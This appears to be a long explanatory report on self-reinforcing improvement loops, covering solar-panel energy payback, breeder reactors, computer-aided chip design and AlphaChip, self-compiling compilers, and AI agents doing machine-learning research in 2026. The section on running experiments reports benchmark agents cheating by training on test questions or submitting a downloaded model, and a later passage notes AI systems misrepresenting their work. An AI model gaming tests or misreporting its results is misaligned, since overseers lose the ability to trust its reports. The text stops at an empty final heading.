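| 5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 13.9 |

Panels wear out eventually, but in a growing stock most of them are young. If every panel lasts 30 years, the limit for a 10-year payback falls only from 10% to about 9.4%.

The limit applies only to a stock with no outside supply, since any industry can grow faster by buying energy from elsewhere. If the stock is growing at a rate *g*, making the new panels takes *g* × *T* times as much energy as the existing panels produce. When *g* × *T* is above 1, the industry uses more energy than it delivers, even though each panel will eventually produce several times the energy used to make it.

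### Solar panels

For decades, the solar industry grew faster than the energy from its own panels could have supported. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) combined 40 studies of the energy needed to make silicon panels. It estimated that a panel made in 1992 took around 5 years to generate that much energy. At that rate, an industry using only energy from its own panels would have needed at least 3.5 years to double its capacity. But installed capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015, doubling in less than two years.

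The difference came from outside, mostly from fossil fuels, according to Golden (2013), *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, which reports work by Michael Dale and Sally Benson at Stanford University. pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) gives their figure for about 2008, when making and installing panels took 75% more energy than the existing panels produced. *g* × *T* was therefore 1.75, so the industry was growing 1.75 times as fast as its own output could have supported. Dale and Benson thought output probably overtook consumption in 2012.

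That was the balance for a single year. Panels took longer to generate as much energy as the industry had used in its whole history. Louwen and colleagues estimated that this cumulative break-even came in 2011 under realistic assumptions about panel performance, with a 95% range of 1997 to 2015. Under their worst-case assumption, the range was 2009 to 2018.

Low-tech Magazine (2015) argued that the solar industry had still used more energy in total than its panels had generated, because companies were making and installing panels in the wrong places. According to Louwen and colleagues' estimates, this could have been true in 2015 only if panels were performing poorly. But the magazine was right that location matters. The same panel takes 50% longer to generate the energy used to make it at a site with two-thirds of the sunshine, and the leading market from 2005 to 2014 was Germany, which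 is not especially sunny.

The payback time also kept falling. Each doubling of installed capacity cut the energy needed to make a panel system by 12 or 13%, so five doublings roughly halved it. By the mid-2010s payback took about a year. An earlier study had concluded that the industry could sustain growth of only about 7% a year with one common type of silicon panel, but Louwen and colleagues point out that it treated the energy needed to make a panel as fixed.

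This decline means that a solar industry powered entirely by its own panels would have sped up as it grew. A payback time of 5 years allows growth of 20% a year, and after five more doublings the limit would be almost 40%. The real industry did not follow that pattern. With payback at about a year, panels could in principle have supplied the energy to double their numbers every eight or nine months, but world capacity doubled roughly every three years, from 230 gigawatts in 2015 to a little over 2,000 in 2024. When the self-supply limit was low, the industry could use fossil energy instead, and by the time panels could have powered their own expansion, the limit was far above the actual growth rate.

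Customers and prices had more influence on how fast solar power grew. Louwen and colleagues attribute much of the growth to falling costs and to government support, such as the guaranteed prices that Germany paid for solar electricity. Panel prices fell from almost $100 per watt in 1975 to about $0.65 at the end of 2014. Around 2008 they stopped falling for a while because manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the refined silicon that goes into the cells. Suppliers then built too many plants, and the glut pushed prices below their long-run trend. Solar panels can help to power a polysilicon plant, but somebody still has to finance and build the plant.

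Forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2014 the International Energy Agency expected between 600 and 1,400 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2040, and the world passed the top of that range about sixteen years early. Forecasters overestimated the growth of breeder reactors, which were much more deliberately planned to supply their own growth.

### Breeder reactors

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. But when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which is also a reactor fuel. Ordinary reactors make some plutonium this way, but less than the uranium-235 they use up. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* how a breeder reactor can make more fuel than it uses. Its designers leave out the water that slows neutrons in an ordinary reactor,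 because fast neutrons release more new neutrons when they split plutonium. One neutron from each split keeps the reaction going, and uranium-238 in the core or in a surrounding "blanket" absorbs many of the others.

A reactor's breeding ratio is the amount of new fuel it makes for each unit it consumes. HyperPhysics' *Fast Breeder Reactors*, a physics reference page, gives a design target of 1.4 and an achieved value of about 1.2. It also gives a target of about ten years for the doubling time, the time one reactor needs to make enough spare fuel to start a second.

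The shortfall in the breeding ratio matters more than it seems to, because only the part of the ratio above 1 adds plutonium. Suppose a reactor needs 4 tons of plutonium, including what is in storage and processing, and consumes 1 ton a year. At a ratio of 1.4 it gains 0.4 tons a year and can fuel a second reactor after 10 years. At 1.2 it gains 0.2 tons a year and needs 20 years. These times correspond to *T* in the payback rule. If operators pool their spare plutonium instead of waiting for each reactor to fill a second core, the fleet can grow by 10% a year at a ratio of 1.4 and 5% at 1.2.

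When governments chose breeder reactors, they expected the number of nuclear reactors to double every decade, or grow by about 7% a year. On these illustrative numbers, breeders could have kept up with that growth at the target breeding ratio, but not at 1.2.

Workers also have to separate plutonium from spent fuel at a reprocessing plant before it can be used again. *Clinch River Breeder Reactor breeding characteristics* found that when the breeding ratio was low, the doubling time depended strongly on how much fuel was held up and lost at this stage. If the reactor in the example sent 2 tons of plutonium a year for reprocessing and the plant lost 2% of it, the loss would equal a tenth of the surplus at a breeding ratio of 1.4 and a fifth at 1.2.

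All of this assumes that the reactor runs most of the time, and many breeders did not. Most were cooled with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. France's Superphénix, the only breeder of commercial size, generated less than 7% of the electricity it could have over its life. At that rate, a reactor designed to double its fuel in ten years at 80% of capacity would need more than a century. Russia's BN-600 did much better, but only because its operators kept it running through 14 sodium fires between 1980 and 1997. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of Cochran and colleagues' history, does not share their pessimism about breeders.

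Even a reliable breeder would have had trouble competing, because the fuel it saved was cheap. At $130 a kilogram, uranium adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or roughly 5% of the cost of electricity from a new water-cooled reactor. Apart from two price peaks, uranium had mostly sold for less than $50 a kilogram. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder would cost at least 25% more to build, which adds about 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, far more than it could save on fuel. Like the steam pump at a colliery, the breeder supplied an input that made up only a small share of the total cost.

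The plan made sense only if uranium became scarce. Scarcity was a reasonable worry in the 1940s, when physicists were not sure there was enough uranium for more than a modest number of bombs. By the 1970s the worry depended on very high forecasts of demand. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) describes a 1974 projection by the US Atomic Energy Commission that the country would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear power in 2008. That would have generated four times as much electricity as the country actually used in 2008. Actual nuclear capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts, and prospectors had kept finding uranium in the meantime.

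In 1977 the US government accepted that breeders would remain 25 to 75% more expensive to build than ordinary reactors. Uranium would have had to cost between $450 and $1,350 a kilogram for breeders to make up the difference. By then the estimated cost of the planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, had grown from $699 million to $1.7 billion. It passed $4 billion before Congress ended the project in 1983.

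Besides cost, another reason was that reprocessing yields plutonium that a country can use in bombs. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium separated for its breeder programme, and President Carter responded by halting commercial reprocessing in the United States. Cochran and colleagues think that this concern and the poor economics did more to end the American breeder programme than safety did.

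India kept pursuing breeder reactors, partly because its planners expected a shortage of uranium. Its Department of Atomic Energy projected a large fleet of breeders, but *Slow and stunted* (Ramana and Suchitra, 2009) found that the planned reactors would need more plutonium than the country would have. The department had also ignored the limits of its reprocessing plants. *The costs of power* (Suchitra and Ramana, 2011) estimated that electricity from the first large Indian breeder would cost 80% more than electricity from the country's heavy-water reactors.

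That breeder, a 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam, started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Nuclear News' *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) dates the start of the project to about 22 years earlier. Designers had hoped that a breeder would produce the fuel for another in ten years, about half the time it took to build this one.

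## Computers that design chips

The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate artillery tables, and for the next ten years most computers did military, scientific or office work. A 1956 newsletter from the US Office of Naval Research has items on computers at a naval proving ground, a missile test centre, several universities and the Toronto stock exchange. Nobody built the first computers to help design other computers, and computers became part of their own supply chain only about a decade after ENIAC, whereas steam engines were part of theirs for much of their early history.

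Computers took over part of the work of designing better computers, which makes this an improvement loop. It has been running for about seventy years, so it has had plenty of time to speed up.

### How software took over the steps

To design a processor, engineers first work out its logic, meaning which simple switching circuits it needs and how they connect. They simulate the logic to see whether it does what they intended. Then they decide where each circuit goes and plan the wires between them. Along the way they check that the design follows the hardware's rules, such as the limit on how many other circuits one output can drive.

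*A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design*, a 1956 conference paper (a later reprint says "circa 1954"), is an early account of using a computer to help design computers. It describes how R. N. Kisch and Seymour Cray, two engineers at Remington Rand Univac, used a Univac 1103 to help them design new machines. Cray later became famous for his supercomputers. Each design used several hundred to several thousand magnetic switches, and the designer wrote an equation for every switch to show which signals went into it. Writing the equations took weeks or months, and Kisch and Cray had made no serious attempt to automate this step.

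The 1103 then read the equations from paper tape and checked them for mistakes, such as a switch with too many inputs or signals that arrived at the wrong moment. Checking several thousand equations by hand took weeks, but the computer usually needed only hours. To run a simulation, the designer took a paper chart of the future control panel and marked the buttons to press. The computer solved all the equations for each tick of the clock and printed a picture of the panel, with a 1 for every light that would be on.

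Finally, the 1103 assigned the switches to cabinets and printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions in a few hours. Because the detailed work now went quickly, designers could complete several rival designs and compare them.

IBM's design automation began with paperwork. In *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (1958), Kloomok, Case and Graff observed that routine work was growing relative to creative engineering. According to *Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 company history by Case, Correia and colleagues, IBM began to track changes to its designs by computer in 1958. Its first full design system drew logic diagrams and worked out the wiring of back panels, while engineers still placed the circuit cards. The second system, in the 1960s, added simulation and automatic placement. EEJournal treats the field's first workshop, held in May 1964, as the start of the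 design software industry.

In each generation, IBM used its existing computers to design larger ones. The 704 and 705 ran the design programs for the generation that included the 7094 II, which had about 9,000 logic circuits. The 7094 and System/360 ran them for the 3033's generation, and System/370 ran them for the 3081's. The 3033 had 90,000 circuits and the 3081 had 460,000. *Solid Logic Design Automation* (Spence, Griffith and colleagues, 1964) describes programs for the IBM 7090 that engineers used in designing System/360 itself.

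Automation became harder to avoid once manufacturers put many circuits on one chip. A technician could correct a faulty circuit board by soldering on an extra wire, but nobody could repair a chip economically, so designers had to fix mistakes before manufacture. By 1981, IBM's programs could place the circuits and complete 96% of the connections on more than 90% of chips, in an hour or two on a large computer. People finished the rest by hand.

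Logic design took the longest to automate. The Computer History Museum's page on early design tools, *1966*, dates commercial logic synthesis to the 1980s. A synthesis program takes a description of what a circuit should do, written much like software, and determines which gates the circuit needs. Engineers still had to decide what the chip was for and write the description.

### What better design methods were worth

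The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint forecasting project of the chip industry, estimated the cost of designing a chip for a portable consumer device with and without recent advances in design methods. ITRS's *Design* (2001) put the cost at about $15 million with the advances made since 1993 and $342 million without them. ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the cost of designing the hardware of a newer chip at $25.7 million, compared with $7.7 billion without such advances.

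Both comparisons rely on an estimate of how many logic gates one designer can finish in a year. That number rose from 4,000 in 1990 to 91,000 in 2001 and 1.2 million in 2011, or about 31% a year. The 2011 chip had 48.9 million gates, so it needed about 41 designer-years. At the 1990 rate it would have needed more than 12,000. Without the advances, companies would have made simpler chips rather than hire 12,000 designers for one phone chip, so nobody actually saved the $7.7 billion.

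New design software also accounts for less of the gain than one might expect. ITRS lists the advances one by one, and sorting them by type gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Multiplied productivity by about |
|---|---|
| New software for design, modelling and verification | 5 |
| Reusing finished blocks of circuitry | 18.5 |
| Repeating identical processor cores on one chip | 2 |
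| Engineers who take a block from start to finish | 1.6 |
| All of these together | 300 |

A factor of five over 21 years is about 8% a year. That probably understates the tools' contribution, because some of the gain from reuse also depended on software to fit old blocks into new chips. But most of the improvement came from reusing existing designs.

The underlying data are also thin. Design & Reuse, a trade website, reported complaints that a famous ITRS slide on design costs rested on figures from one company and one design. A Japanese working group put designer productivity in 1999 at six to twelve times the figure ITRS used. The multiples could be far off, though the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

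### Moore's law and its researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. This rate held roughly steady for decades while computers did more and more of the design work. If using better computers to design better chips had become the main driver of progress, chips should have improved faster and faster, or the same progress should have needed fewer people.

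Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Because growth held steady while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. Research effort grew by about 7% a year for a little more than four decades to keep the pace constant.

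Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money that a company spends on design software or computers also counts as research effort. Some of the 18-fold increase therefore comes from spending on the tools used to design chips, not from hiring more people.

A loop can work as intended and still not speed up progress. One reason is that computers took over only some of the tasks. Suppose a design takes 20 weeks, 12 for logic and 8 for checking and layout. A computer that does the 8 weeks' work in an afternoon cuts the total by about 40%. A computer 100 times as fast would then save only most of that afternoon. The share of the work that the machine does limits the gain, as with fuel savings at a coal mine.

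The work also grew. IBM's engineers realised early on that one important kind of simulation, which shows how a circuit behaves when part of it is faulty, could take time proportional to the cube of the circuit's size. If so, a machine with ten times as many circuits needs 1,000 times as much simulation, which takes 100 times as long even on a computer that is ten times as fast.

People had to find ways round this. At IBM, an engineer named Edward Eichelberger proposed design rules that let a tester load and read a chip's storage elements directly. Test programs could then treat a large circuit as a set of smaller, simpler ones. Case and colleagues wrote that progress in design algorithms partly determined how much of a chip's potential designers could use. People had to keep coming up with new ideas just so that computer-aided design could keep up with the chips it helped to produce.

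Another reason is that smaller transistors come mainly from better manufacturing. Design software helps engineers use a billion transistors but does not by itself shrink them. The 2001 ITRS complained that investment in manufacturing processes had "by far dominated" investment in design technology. Computers also helped with manufacturing, for example by simulating how a pattern would print on silicon and correcting it in advance. But much of the research happened in laboratories and factories, with machines and materials that no design program could replace.

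Chip companies also planned around Moore's law. Equipment makers and chip designers knew from the roadmap what the next generation would require, so a company that got better tools might have hired fewer researchers instead of moving ahead of its suppliers. This would make progress look steadier than the technology required. But planning can't explain why the number of researchers rose so much.

The industry needed the 18-fold increase even with the help of ever better computers, and without them Moore's law might have slowed much sooner. But this history shows that progress doesn't have to accelerate just because each computer helps to design a better one. For decades, the gains from better computers went into offsetting the growing difficulty of the next step.

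### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, which does part of the placement step, is the best-known attempt to give more of this loop to AI. A processor contains large components called macros, mostly blocks of memory, and huge numbers of tiny standard cells that carry out the logic. AlphaChip decides where the macros go, which affects the length of the wires and therefore the chip's speed and power use. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

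Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to learning a game. AlphaChip starts from an empty grid and places one macro at a time. A conventional program then arranges clusters of standard cells around the macros. The system scores the layout on wire length, density and wiring congestion, and a neural network learns from the score. Google trains the network on blocks from earlier chips before using it on a new one. It can then produce a layout in hours, while people might take weeks or months.

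Google uses AlphaChip to help design its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs its AI models. It reports that AlphaChip produced 10 block layouts for the TPU v5e, 15 for the v5p and 25 for the next generation, Trillium, and that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each new chip. *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* says Google also used the method for Ironwood, which followed Trillium. The loop is fairly direct, since AI lays out parts of the chips that later AI models run on, but it covers only one step of the design.

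Other researchers have questioned whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. They mainly compare it with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the search continues. In 2022 a group inside Google reported that a well-made version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google's reviewers decided that the experiments did not support the group's claims and declined to publish the work. A university team then tried to reproduce AlphaChip's method and published similar doubts in 2023.

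*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply on behalf of the method's inventors, argues that the university team did not run the method properly. According to the reply, the team skipped the practice stage, and on one test processor an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a trained one could do in six. It says the team also used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too soon, and tested the method on older kinds of chip. *Nature*, which had published the original research, investigated the complaints and upheld the paper, with an addendum.

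The university team then reran its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). The team used the trained network that Google released in 2024 and also tried training its own. It added more modern test chips, raised the number of processes to 256 and doubled the length of training. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing. The team adds that, as of November 2025, Google had not made all of the original data and code available.

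This answers most of Google's objections, but Google trains AlphaChip on its own earlier TPUs, and outsiders don't have those designs. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind comparison inside Google in 2020. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. But software licences prevent Google from publishing the details.

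Defenders of Google's method argue that the company would never put poor layouts into a multibillion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. That seems right, and it is good evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned conventional program would have done worse. Conventional methods such as simulated annealing also run on computers. So if the critics are right, computers still help design the chips that go into computers, but machine learning has added less to that process than Google says.

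### Language models and chip design in 2026

AlphaChip arranges components that other people have designed. Language models can help design the components themselves, because engineers describe a chip's logic in languages such as Verilog, which look much like ordinary programming languages. An AI agent can write a circuit description, run it in a simulator, read the errors and try again. Among the systems that *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) covers in its survey is Nvidia's VerilogCoder, which traces signals through a simulation to find out where its code went wrong. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's name for chip design software.)

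These agents have moved into commercial products. In February 2026, Cadence and Siemens, two of the main suppliers of design software, announced agents for designing and verifying chips, according to *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). The paper also cites HWE-Bench, which tests whether agents can repair real hardware bugs.

AI companies have started to use their models on their own chips as well. Nvidia trained a language model called ChipNeMo on its internal documents to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for design tools and summarise bug reports. Google's AlphaEvolve suggested a simplification to an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's models had helped to shrink parts of the chip it was developing with Broadcom. He said human experts would have found the same improvements eventually, but would have taken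 another month to reach some of them because they were so far down their lists. If that is typical, AI was saving time on work people already knew how to do.

AI has gone further and generated the logic of a few manufactured chips. In Chip-Chat, a 2023 project, an engineer designed a small 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4. The model wrote all of the circuit description, and the team sent it to a factory that used technology from around 2001. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead generated a processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs, which took about five hours. The chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of Intel's 80486SX, which came out in 1991.

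Both chips show that AI can get from an idea to working silicon with little human design work. But they were decades behind the best processors of their time, and they were designed with early versions of the technology. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these chips are weak evidence of what an agent could design in late 2026.

Verification may limit agents more than writing the design does. By 2011 ITRS was already calling verification a bottleneck of "crisis proportions", and if a mistake reaches the factory, the company has to pay for a new set of masks, the templates used to print the chip. An agent that can write ten designs in a day also creates ten designs to check. Agents can help with the checking too. Models are now very good at proofs, so proving that a circuit matches its specification is an obvious use for them, but somebody still has to make sure that the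 specification describes the right chip.

### Design time and factory time

Faster design shortens only part of the cycle. ITRS measured manufacturing time in weeks and design and verification time in months or years. Suppose design takes 24 months and manufacturing takes 4. If AI cut design time to almost nothing, the time from one chip to the next would fall from 28 months to about 4, a sevenfold improvement. After that, better AI designers could not shorten the cycle further unless manufacturing also got faster.

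Smaller savings in design time also matter. ITRS suggested a deliberately simple rule that a week of design time is worth about 1% of performance, because competitors' chips keep improving in the meantime. By that rule, a layout tool that saved six weeks would be worth about as much as making the chip 6% faster.

Google's dates suggest that the real delays are longer than the example allows. According to Goldie and colleagues, the company sent the TPU v5e design to manufacture in August 2020, the v5p in September 2021 and Trillium in October 2022. Google announced them to customers in August 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, respectively, so the gaps ranged from about a year and a half to three years. Some of that time probably went into testing, building servers and writing software, and Google may have used the chips itself before selling access to them. Even so, saving a few weeks on layout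 shortens a cycle of this length only slightly.

A new chip design can be put into production faster if an existing factory can make it. Smaller transistors need new manufacturing processes and often new machines, and a large increase in the number of chips needs new factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They mention chips and chip design tools as an earlier feedback loop, and argue that AI research could differ because AI may come to do a much larger share of the work.

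### Compilers that compile themselves

Software has its own version of this loop, which doesn't have to wait for a factory to make anything. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers have been able to translate their own code since the early 1960s, when Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp.

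Suppose that programmers improve a compiler so that the programs it produces run 10% faster. They first translate the new compiler's code with the old compiler. The resulting copy produces faster programs but runs at the old speed itself, because the old compiler made it. They then use this copy to translate the same code again, and the second copy runs 10% faster too. If they repeat the step, the third copy is identical to the second. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, check for errors by comparing the second and third copies, since any difference means that something is wrong.

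So the loop gives one extra gain and then stops. A compiler's output depends on the methods its programmers wrote into it, not on how fast it runs. A faster compiler saves programmers some waiting, which may help them write the next version sooner, but it doesn't supply new ideas for improving code.

Progress from those ideas has been slow. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, made a rough estimate. He assumed that programs run about four times as fast with a compiler's optimisations switched on as with them off, and attributed the difference to 36 years of research. That is a doubling every 18 years, or about 4% a year, while hardware at the time was improving by about 60% a year.

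The estimate measures only the speed of the finished program, and some kinds of program speed up by much more than a factor of four. It also leaves out the main reason people use compilers, which is that writing machine instructions by hand is slow and difficult. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity. Compilers had already raised it a great deal, and much of the software engineers use to design new chips would have been far harder to write without them.

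## AI systems doing machine-learning research

A language model, unlike a compiler, can suggest a change to the software that trains its successor, write the change and test whether it helps. AI companies now give their models a lot of this work. The companies published many figures about it in 2026, but most describe how much the models do, and only a few are relevant to how fast AI is improving.

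Most improvements to a model come from small experiments. A researcher might ask whether more mathematics in the training text would make a model better at reasoning. To find out, someone writes the code, trains two small models that differ only in that respect, and compares their scores. If the difference looks real, a colleague reviews the change before it goes into the next large training run. AI systems are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

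### Writing and speeding up code

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when it released an early version of its programming agent, Claude Code. That figure excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when those are included. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported on, the company said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September.

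These shares measure only who typed the code. Engineers still set the goals and review the results, but they need to explain less than they used to. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, so the 76% figure may be too high.

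Models are especially good at making programs faster, because a computer can time each attempt. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

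Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gives a better idea of what such gains are worth in practice. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation therefore took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. On a three-month training run, 1% is less than a day. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is a one-time gain.

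### Running experiments

PostTrainBench, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), tests a broader task than speeding up a program, and one closer to a researcher's job. An agent gets one powerful chip, ten hours and a language model that has had only its basic training. It has to make the model as good as possible at a particular test, such as competition mathematics. The agent must find or create the training data, choose a method and run the training without help.

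The best agent averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers released. The developers had far more time and computing power, and their versions had to perform well across a wide range of tasks. On a test of using software tools, one agent's model scored 89%, while the official version scored 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it. The best agent used Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

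In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model ended up no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

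The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Such failures are a risk when agents can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score, because some ideas will work only under the conditions of the test.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested how well Claude could choose the next step in a research project, using 129 moments from real work sessions when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude was shown the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 moments when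 the researcher had chosen well, the model's suggestion was rated higher only about 20% of the time.

TasteVal, a test by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), is a fairer comparison because it removed the models' advantage in writing code. The human experts and the models only decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The test used eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 recruited experts. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with its experiments, so it needed roughly 43% as much computing to get equally far.

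That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, models did not match the best human attempts until around mid-2026. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss, because many people expected good judgement about experiments to be one of the last things AI would learn.

TasteVal still gave the models their questions. Deciding which questions a laboratory should work on still seems to be mostly a human job. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, and OpenAI says people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI also found that decisions such as what to work on, or whether to continue, made up very little of the text its agents produced. This finding is weak evidence, because a decision can be a single sentence and the code that follows from it can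 run to thousands of lines.

### Reviewing the work

More code and more experiments mean more to check. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before anyone can merge it. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. That is still useful, because excellent engineers had missed all of those bugs.

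People still review a lot of code, and Anthropic says this has become a bottleneck. Checking results poses the same problem. When an agent reports a promising result, someone has to work out whether it comes from a real improvement or a mistake in the experiment. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

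### Why AI companies automate their own work early

Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, so an agent doesn't need hands or a laboratory. Much of it produces a score within hours, which a company can use to check an agent's work and to train the next agent. AI companies also know their own workflows well, as Forethought noted. A company that speeds up its own research may pull ahead of its competitors, whereas automating another company's accounting only earns it a fee.

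AI companies also get their models at a discount, much as collieries got their coal. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the tenth who used it most were using more than $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI figures reported by Long Yue (龙玥) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Few outside firms would spend that much on every employee. But the chips that run these models could have served customers or trained new models instead, whereas the collieries used small coal that they couldn't sell. Researchers also use new models before the public does.

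### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. It is one level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership to full autonomy.

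The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) explained the method in September 2026. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

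A model that grades its own contribution may overrate it, although the same bias would presumably have affected the February figure. The bigger limitation is that the index measures how people and AI divide the work, so it would be 26% whether the company's research was going twice as fast as before or no faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

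The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in the research department. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described it as three days' work for every one by a human researcher. But by Long's account, OpenAI added up how long the agents ran and divided by eight hours, so one agent running round the clock counts as three working days, whether or not it achieves anything. A ratio of 3.1 is about what you would get if every researcher kept one agent running all the time.

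OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It warned that its computing power had also grown substantially, so agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects its overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

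The head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take another view in an interview that The News International reported in late November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October analysis. The analysis is better evidence, because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

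Some companies have asked their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also had reason to doubt self-reports from its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

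### METR's assessment of Anthropic

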